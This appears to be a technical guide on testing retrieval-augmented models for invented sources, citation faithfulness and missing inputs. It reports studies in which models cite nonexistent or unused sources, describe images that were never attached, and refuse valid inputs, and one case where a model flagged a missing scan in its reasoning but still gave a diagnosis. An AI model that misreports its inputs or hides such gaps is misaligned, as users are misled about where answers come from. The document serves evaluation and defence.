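| What to record | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A source number outside the range | A citation of source 7 | Software compares each number with the source count |
| A quotation that matches no source | A made-up newspaper sentence credited to source 2 | Software searches the original prompt |
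| A description of an absent source | "The remaining sources concern other bridges" | Software finds likely phrases, and a person reads them |
| Accuracy | The right repair cost | A person or model compares the answer with the reference |
| Refusal | "The sources do not give a reopening date" | A model classifies the response, and a person checks a sample |

The tester should report accuracy and refusals separately for each number of sources, since an average could hide the fact that a model answers well with ten sources but refuses whenever it has three.

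### Checking a sample answer

The automatic checks on source numbers and quotations that help filter training data also work on a model's answers. For example, the Pleias answer about Helsby, the Cheshire village on the A5117 road, cites source 8 for the road's route and source 7 for the village's population. The question comes from HotpotQA, so the prompt had ten sources.

Both numbers pass because they are between 1 and 10. If the model had given the same answer to a prompt with three sources, both would fail.

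Before comparing each quotation with its source, the software should remove differences in line breaks and spacing. Where the model has shortened a quotation with an ellipsis, as the Pleias models learned to do, the software should split the quotation and search for each part separately.

| Cited source | Number between 1 and 10 | Exact quotation | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | No | All seven words in order, with seven extra words between them in the source |
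| 7 | Yes | Yes | The whole quotation |

The quotation from source 8 reads "The A5117 runs between Shotwick and Helsby". The source describes the A5117 as a road in Cheshire and then continues "It runs between Shotwick and Helsby", so the model has merged two sentences. A strict check would count this as a fabricated quotation, although the source is real and contains the fact.

A more tolerant check measures how much of the quotation appears in the source in the right order. Langlais and colleagues suggest using an alignment algorithm, which finds the best match between two sequences while allowing for gaps. The tester should decide how close a match must be by using a sample of answers that a person has already judged. A person should still read borderline cases, because changing one word or date can reverse the meaning of an otherwise perfect quotation.

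Neither check would find every invented source. In the Helsby example, the model's analysis describes "all other sources" as irrelevant because they discuss different places. The prompt contained ten sources, so this is a reasonable summary. If the prompt had contained only the two sources the model used, the same sentence would describe documents that did not exist, and it would include no number or quotation for software to check. The tester can search the short-list responses for phrases such as "other sources" and "remaining documents", then read those passages.

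### How many prompts to use

A small test can miss a rare failure. If a model invents a source in a share p of prompts, the chance of seeing no inventions in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 prompts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees none in 300 prompts can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, if n prompts produce no inventions, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

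Each source count needs its own 300 prompts, because a good result with ten sources is little evidence of how the model will do with three. The thirteen counts from zero to twelve require 3,900 prompts. The version without the source that contains the answer adds 3,600, because the prompts with no sources are the same in both versions.

The 300 prompts for each count should use 300 different questions. Running one question 300 times would measure the failure rate for that question only, and at a temperature of zero it would normally produce the same response every time. The tester can reuse the 300 questions at every count, which makes it easier to see the count at which the model starts to fail on a particular question.

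This test is practical for a small model. Pleias estimates that its 1.2-billion-parameter model takes about 20 seconds to generate a complex response on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. At that speed, 3,900 prompts would take about 22 hours.

A limit of 1% may still be too high. At that rate, a service that answers 100,000 questions a month could give 1,000 answers with invented sources. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts for each count, or 39,000 in total. A tester could save work by using the extra prompts only on the counts that users will encounter most often.

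If the model invents any sources, the tester should report a range as well as a percentage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use the Wilson interval, which works well for rare events, in *Cited but Unused*, a study of a different citation fault. In one model, they found 6 cases among 498, an observed rate of 1.2% with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 2.6%.

### Separating the number of sources from the length

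A model that fails when given three sources may fail because the prompt is short, rather than because there are few sources. Levy and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the number of documents from the length of the prompt. They started with the twenty documents that MuSiQue supplies for each question, then removed distractors in stages until only the two to four documents needed for the answer remained. Each time, they lengthened the remaining documents with surrounding text from the same Wikipedia articles until the total length matched the original. They also kept the important information in similar positions. For 2WikiMultiHopQA, they went from ten documents to two.

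Researchers tested two sizes of model from each of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families. Most did better with fewer documents, by up to 10% on MuSiQue and up to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The effect was weaker in the smaller models, and the Qwen2.5 models scored about the same however many documents they were given.

The results for an earlier model, Llama 3.1 70B, show both effects. The MuSiQue scores below measure word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers, with 1 being a perfect match.

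| Prompt length in tokens | 2–4 documents | 10 documents | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Scores fall from left to right in most rows as the number of documents rises. They fall further from top to bottom as the prompts get longer, but the rows contain different questions, so the longer prompts may also have had harder ones. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) provides stronger evidence about length because it found a drop even without distracting material.

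These models were not trained for the experiment, and they gave short answers without citations, so Levy and colleagues could not have observed invented sources. Their results are still useful for comparison because an ordinary model does as well or better when the list gets shorter but still contains the answer. If a specialised model does worse with the shorter list, its training is a likely cause.

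A developer can adapt the design to test for the source-count failure by using four kinds of prompt. The example lengths below fit in the Pleias models' 4,096-token context.

| | 600 tokens of sources | 1,500 tokens of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Three sources | 200 tokens each | 500 tokens each |
| Ten sources | 60 tokens each | 150 tokens each |

The two kinds of prompt with three sources are the most informative. If the model invents sources only in the shorter version, the cause is probably the prompt's length rather than the number of sources. The prompts with ten sources are less useful for counting invented source numbers, but they show whether accuracy changes with length. The tester must also check that the text added to a distractor does not contain the answer.

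### A robustness score that would miss this failure

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, used a more ordinary setting to measure how models respond to different numbers of documents. They gave 11 models the top 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 search results for 1,500 questions, using two search systems and three document orders.

Their measure, *retrieval size robustness*, compares a model's answers to each question across retrieval sizes. At every size above the smallest, the model earns a point if its answer is at least as good as its answers at all smaller sizes. The score is the share of possible points that the model earns.

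All 11 models scored above 80%, including one with only a billion parameters, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. For most models, average accuracy generally rose as the researchers added documents. But a longer list of documents often corrected one answer and spoiled another, and the average hid many of these changes. Cao and colleagues estimate that accuracy would have risen much more if the models had kept every correct answer they gave with a shorter list.

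These high scores reveal little about the failure that Pleias reported, because the measure penalises a model only for getting worse as the list grows. The following made-up results for a single question show the problem.

| Result | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mistake | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | 80% |
| Fails on long lists | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
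| Fails on short lists | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |
| Always fails | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 100% |

A model gets a perfect score if it fails only on short lists or if it is always wrong, so a weak model can look robust.

The measure suits the experiment by Cao and colleagues, where a longer list might contain an answer that the shorter one lacked, so a good model's answers should improve or stay the same as the list grows. In the test described here, the source with the answer is present at every count above zero, so the comparison can be reversed. At each count, the model earns a point if its answer is at least as good as its answers at all larger counts up to the training maximum. The model in the table that fails on short lists would then score 60% instead of 100%. The tester would still need to report accuracy next to the score, because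 a model that is always wrong would also get 100%.

### Real sources that the model did not use

A citation can pass every check above and still mislead the reader about where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, using Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built for RAG. They gave it questions from Natural Questions with five documents each, and it never cited a document number outside those five. If that covers all 1,444 questions in the dataset, the model's rate of invented source numbers was probably below about 0.2%. They did not test whether the number of documents affects how often the model invents sources, so the result may not hold for other numbers of documents.

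The researchers then added words from the model's own answers to documents that did not support those answers. For example, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. They added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with two others.

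When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document came from an unrelated search, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model often answers first and then looks for a document with matching words.

The 57% figure is the share of planted documents that the model cited in one version of the experiment, not the share of its ordinary citations that are false. The planted words may also have influenced some answers. When the researchers supplied only the altered document, the model produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases.

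Abbas and colleagues measured a rate closer to that of everyday use. They changed a fact, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gave the old fact, it had answered from memory instead of using the passages. Across six models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify came from memory. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

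The share of answers that came from memory depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For one seven-billion-parameter model, it was 4.6% when they moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Varying the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no significant difference. Software that judges whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory.

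A developer can also test whether a model answers from memory by changing a fact in the source that contains the answer and asking again. The original fact must be real, because a model has no memory of a fictional bridge. The new value also has to replace the old one everywhere, including in titles. In their first attempt, Abbas and colleagues edited only the text of each passage, so a model could still read the original year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and this roughly doubled the measured rates.

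## Missing inputs that varying the count does not cover

A model trained on one to ten sources has learned that lists can be short, but it can still go wrong when its sources do not contain the answer, when it has no sources, or when a question refers to an image or file that nobody attached.

### Sources that lack the answer

When Langlais and colleagues asked about Magnus Carlsen's wife, the model had sources, but they contained no information about her. The model answered with a biography of Carlsen instead of refusing.

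A model that drifts in this way doesn't address the question, but it may invent nothing. Every source it cites can be real and every quotation exact, so its answer would pass the checks on source numbers and quotations. This drift can happen with one source or with ten, so varying the count doesn't train the model to avoid it.

The Pleias models have a step that should catch such cases. After analysing the sources, the model labels them extensive, basic, incomplete or infeasible, and "infeasible" should lead to a refusal. Langlais and colleagues do not report which label the model chose for Carlsen. It may have treated several paragraphs about the right person as sufficient. The mismatched queries in about 5% of the training data train a model only to detect sources about an entirely different subject.

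### No sources at all

A list can be empty for ordinary reasons. A search may find nothing, a filter may reject every result, or the search server may be down.

In training data with one to ten sources, source 1 is always there, so a model is not penalized for citing it without checking that it exists, just as a model trained on exactly ten sources is not penalized for citing source 7 without checking. Because a source follows the question in every training example, a model that has to generate text right after the question may also continue the list by writing a source.

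Adding zero to the range closes this gap. If the developer draws the count evenly from zero to ten, one example in eleven has no sources, or about 284,000 in a dataset the size of Pleias's. The target for these examples has to be a refusal, whereas Jin and colleagues kept the correct answer as the target in their zero-source examples.

A few lines of code can count the sources before calling the model and show a fixed message if there are none, which is more reliable than training. This suits a tool in which every question needs a source, but it is awkward in a chatbot, where a user who types "thank you" triggers no search and still expects a normal reply.

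Counting the sources doesn't help when the missing input isn't one of them. Suppose a tenant asks whether a clause in "the attached lease" is legal, but the upload failed. The search returns three real articles on tenancy law, so the source list looks complete, and the model may describe a lease it never received.

### Images that nobody attached

Researchers have studied this error most closely with images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories such as radiology, birds and newspapers. They sent the questions as text, with no picture and no mention that one was missing. They define a *mirage* as an answer that describes a nonexistent visual input without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging that the input is absent.

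The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, every model produced mirages more than 60% of the time. In some families, the newest version did so more often than older ones.

The models invented specific details. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described microscopic features that fit its answer. Asked what language a newspaper was in, Gemini 3 Pro answered Spanish and quoted the mastheads of *El Financiero* and *El País* as evidence. On a lower reasoning setting, the same model answered Chinese.

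Asadi and colleagues then added a common evaluation instruction, which told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence. This made the models more likely to assume that the evidence was there, and most now produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

The 60% figure depends on a broad scoring rule. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted as a mirage any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. A confident one-word guess would therefore count, even if it described nothing.

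Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations. They describe hallucinations as ungrounded details within a valid setting, such as made-up citations in an essay. By that definition, citing source 7 from a list of three is closer to a mirage, because the model treats an absent document as part of the prompt.

### Diagnoses without a scan

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, applied the same idea to medicine. Vohra asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a skin mole, but attached no image. Some prompts included no patient details, while others gave one of 12 combinations of age, sex and race. Vohra repeated each prompt 100 times, producing 11,700 responses.

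The models declined about 82% of the time and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%, according to the university's own account, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026). But the rates Vohra gives for separate patient groups imply large differences between models, with GPT-5.4 inventing a diagnosis in nearly half of its responses, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in under 1%.

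None of these is a rate for ordinary use, because every prompt included a false statement that one image was attached. Vohra also required the models to fill in a form with a diagnosis field, though they could leave it empty.

Small changes in wording could have a large effect. When the prompt described a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude refused every time. The same change had little effect on GPT-5.4, so a tester who tries only one phrasing may judge one model correctly and badly overrate another.

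In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. Software that passed on only that field would have delivered the diagnosis without the warning. A RAG model that writes an analysis before its answer could do the same, so a tester should check that a gap noted in the analysis also appears in the answer. Asking the model whether it has the input does not replace this check, because Claude's form had a field for that question and Claude stated in all 100 responses that an image was present.

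### Results on newer models

All of these models now have successors. Anthropic tests its own models for what it calls input hallucinations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts that needed a tool the model did not have and another 500 with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders. The model avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the prompts that needed a missing tool and 93.8% of those with missing material.

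Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with different safeguards), reports that the model is less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs. The comparison is with other Claude models on Anthropic's own tests, so we can't tell from it how the model would do on the 200 picture questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a related weakness in conversations about health. GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking questions when information might be missing.

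### Whether the cause is the same

These commercial models invented inputs, although nobody has suggested that they were trained on a fixed number of documents. Fixed-count training is therefore not necessary for the error. Even if a developer varies the count perfectly, some models will probably still describe things they were never given.

The image studies don't show that the Pleias failure had the same cause. Asadi and colleagues call their account of the mechanism inferential. The inputs also changed differently, since the image studies removed the only image, while the Pleias prompts still had a list, but a shorter one.

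There is nevertheless a plausible common cause, which is training in which the input is never missing. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, set it out mathematically. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer, and let H stand for the uncertainty that remains about the answer. A model that learns to answer as well as possible without looking at the image has a loss that exceeds the best achievable loss by

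H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

This is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the wording of the question nearly gives the answer away, the difference is close to zero and training does little to make the model look at the image. Without the image, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the researchers' own questions correctly.

Their other argument is closer to the problem with source counts. If no training example has a missing image, the loss doesn't depend on what the model would do when an image is missing. Training only on examples with exactly ten sources likewise leaves the model's response to three sources undetermined. The argument assumes that real training data contain no questions with missing images, which outsiders can't check for the commercial models.

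### What each safeguard stops

A safeguard can prevent an error or just make the output look correct while the error remains. The table separates the two, and the sections after it explain the entries.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it hides or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training on missing inputs with a refusal as the target | Answers based on no source at all | Leaves some errors when the sources are on the right subject but lack the answer |
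| Stating the true source count | Wrong assumptions about the length of the list | Leaves unsupported claims |
| Allowing only valid source numbers | Citations of source 7 from a list of three | Hides an invented source behind a real number |
| Software that inserts the quotation | Made-up and garbled quotations | Hides an irrelevant answer behind exact quotations |
| Checking links | Links to pages that do not exist | Hides an unsupported claim behind a working link |

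### Training on missing inputs

The best evidence for training with absent inputs comes from the same work by Ahmed and colleagues. They paired each of 3,000 questions in turn with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from a different field. They trained a model to answer correctly when it had the correct image and to refuse in the other three cases. Before this, they trained the model's image-processing part to tell correct images from incorrect ones.

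They tested 10 base models on 1,000 new questions, with repeat runs for some of them. The models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the invalid images before training and 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. Mirages on black images disappeared, and the remaining errors were concentrated on wrong images from the same field.

Each of these image cases has a counterpart in documents. A black image resembles an empty list of documents, an image from another field resembles a mismatched query, and a wrong image from the same field resembles the Carlsen sources. If the parallel holds, models should learn easily from examples with zero sources, and sources on the right subject that lack the answer will remain the hardest case even after training.

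Training models on generic refusals, without the altered images, did not produce the effect. A RAG developer could copy the successful design by using each question several times: once with the source that answers it, once with only distractors on the same subject, once with unrelated sources and once with an empty list. Because the question stays the same, the model has to use the sources to determine whether to refuse.

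The drawback is that a model may also refuse when it has what it needs. Four copies of one model, trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, wrongly refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images. A developer who trains once could get any rate in that range, so the accuracy figures from the count sweep matter as much here as the figures for invention. The experiment also used black pictures to stand in for missing ones and did not test prompts with nothing attached.

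A separate program can do part of this work before the model answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a detector that classifies an image as related to the question, unrelated, or blank. The system lets the model answer only if the image is related, and otherwise refuses. The paper's headline error rate counts mistakes as a share of all test inputs, a quarter of which were valid, so a reported rate of 3% would mean that 4% of the invalid inputs got through. A similar detector for documents would stop unrelated sources but would probably let the Carlsen sources through, because they are related to the question.

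### Stating the source count

A line such as "There are 3 sources." adds only a few words to a prompt and gives the model a fact it might otherwise assume wrongly. The evidence that models react to such lines comes from false ones. Asadi and colleagues found that chat applications detected missing images more often than the same companies' programming interfaces did. When they added the false line "Number of attachments: 1", the applications produced mirages at rates similar to those of the programming interfaces.

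In another test, Asadi and colleagues truthfully told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried, which they take as a sign that it had switched to a more cautious way of answering.

The software should therefore count the documents after filtering and shortening the list, immediately before it sends the prompt, rather than take the number from a template.

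A small specialised model may ignore a line in the prompt that states the number of sources unless its training prompts contained such a line. In fixed-count training the line would always state the same number, so the model would not learn to use it. A model that gets the number of sources right can still attribute to one of them a date it doesn't contain.

### Allowing only valid source numbers

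Software can block invented source numbers as the model writes. When the model is about to write a source number, the software sets the probability of every number above k, the number of sources, to zero and rescales the rest. With three sources, the model can then write only 1, 2 or 3. The software must also handle multi-digit numbers, since a model that has written "1" could still add a "0". If there are no sources, it must stop the model from starting a citation.

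This guarantees only that the number is valid. In the Eskerby example, suppose the model has already written that Tarn Bridge reopened in June 2021. For the citation, it assigns probabilities of 60% to source 7, 30% to source 2 and 10% to source 3. Blocking source 7 raises source 2 to 75% and source 3 to 25%. The model will then probably credit the date to source 2, even though that source is about the cost of repairs.

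The claim is still false, but the error is now harder to detect. A check that each cited source number exists would have caught the citation to source 7, but it will pass the citation to source 2. A reader who opens source 2 can still find the mistake, though many won't look.

The developer can keep the warning by recording how much probability the software removed. A citation where it removed 60% deserves a review or a second attempt, and one where it removed almost nothing probably doesn't. The restriction doesn't affect sentences without a number, such as a remark that "the remaining sources" concern other bridges.

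### Letting software insert the quotation

Citation systems can go further by having software copy quotations directly from the source documents, so that the model can't alter them. Software developer Simon Willison traces the idea to Matt Yeung's "Deterministic Quoting".

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a system of this kind. The developer sends the documents with the question and turns on citations for all of them. Anthropic's software splits plain text and PDF files into sentences, or uses the developer's own divisions. Claude writes its answer with citations in an internal format, and the software converts each citation into a document number, a location and the quoted text. The quoted text doesn't count towards the model's output.

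This largely confirms what Langlais and colleagues guessed from outside Anthropic. They complained that Anthropic did not document how it divided the text and that some quotations ran to a whole paragraph. The current page explains the divisions, and developers can set their own to get shorter or longer passages.

Anthropic guarantees that the citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, and adds in its example code that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations outside them. For a text document, this rules out citing source 7 in the Eskerby example.

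The guarantee covers the citation but not the claim next to it. Claude could still write that the bridge reopened in June 2021 and cite the real sentence about its closure, or cite nothing. Anthropic warns that the system doesn't guarantee a citation for each value a developer asks it to extract, and that a prompt demanding only structured data may produce few citations or none. An application that needs a source for every claim has to reject claims without one.

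The Carlsen answer could pass through such a system with every quotation accurate. The feature doesn't cover missing images, because it cites only text. It also can't cite a scanned PDF without extractable text, even though the user supplied the file.

### Checking cited links

When a model cites web pages, software can test whether the pages exist. Rao and colleagues released urlhealth, a small program that requests each address and, if the page is missing, uses the Wayback Machine to tell dead pages from ones that probably never existed.

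The researchers gave three models the program as a tool, so each could check and replace its own links while answering 435 questions. The table shows the share of links that failed.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4 times |

The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

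The model also has to act on the tool's result. In a preliminary run, the much smaller GPT-5 nano called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers failed. With a model as small as the ones Pleias trains, having ordinary software delete the bad links would be safer.

The program checks whether a link works but does not read the page to see whether it supports the claim. A model that has invented a fact can therefore pass the check by replacing a dead link with a link to any working page on the subject. The check also can't catch a genuine newspaper report that the model remembers from pretraining and presents as a supplied source.

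Comparing each cited address with the addresses the search returned would catch that case. Rao and colleagues propose a similar rule for future systems, under which a model could cite only pages it had visited. For a RAG system with numbered documents, the check on source numbers already does this if it compares the numbers with the list the model received.
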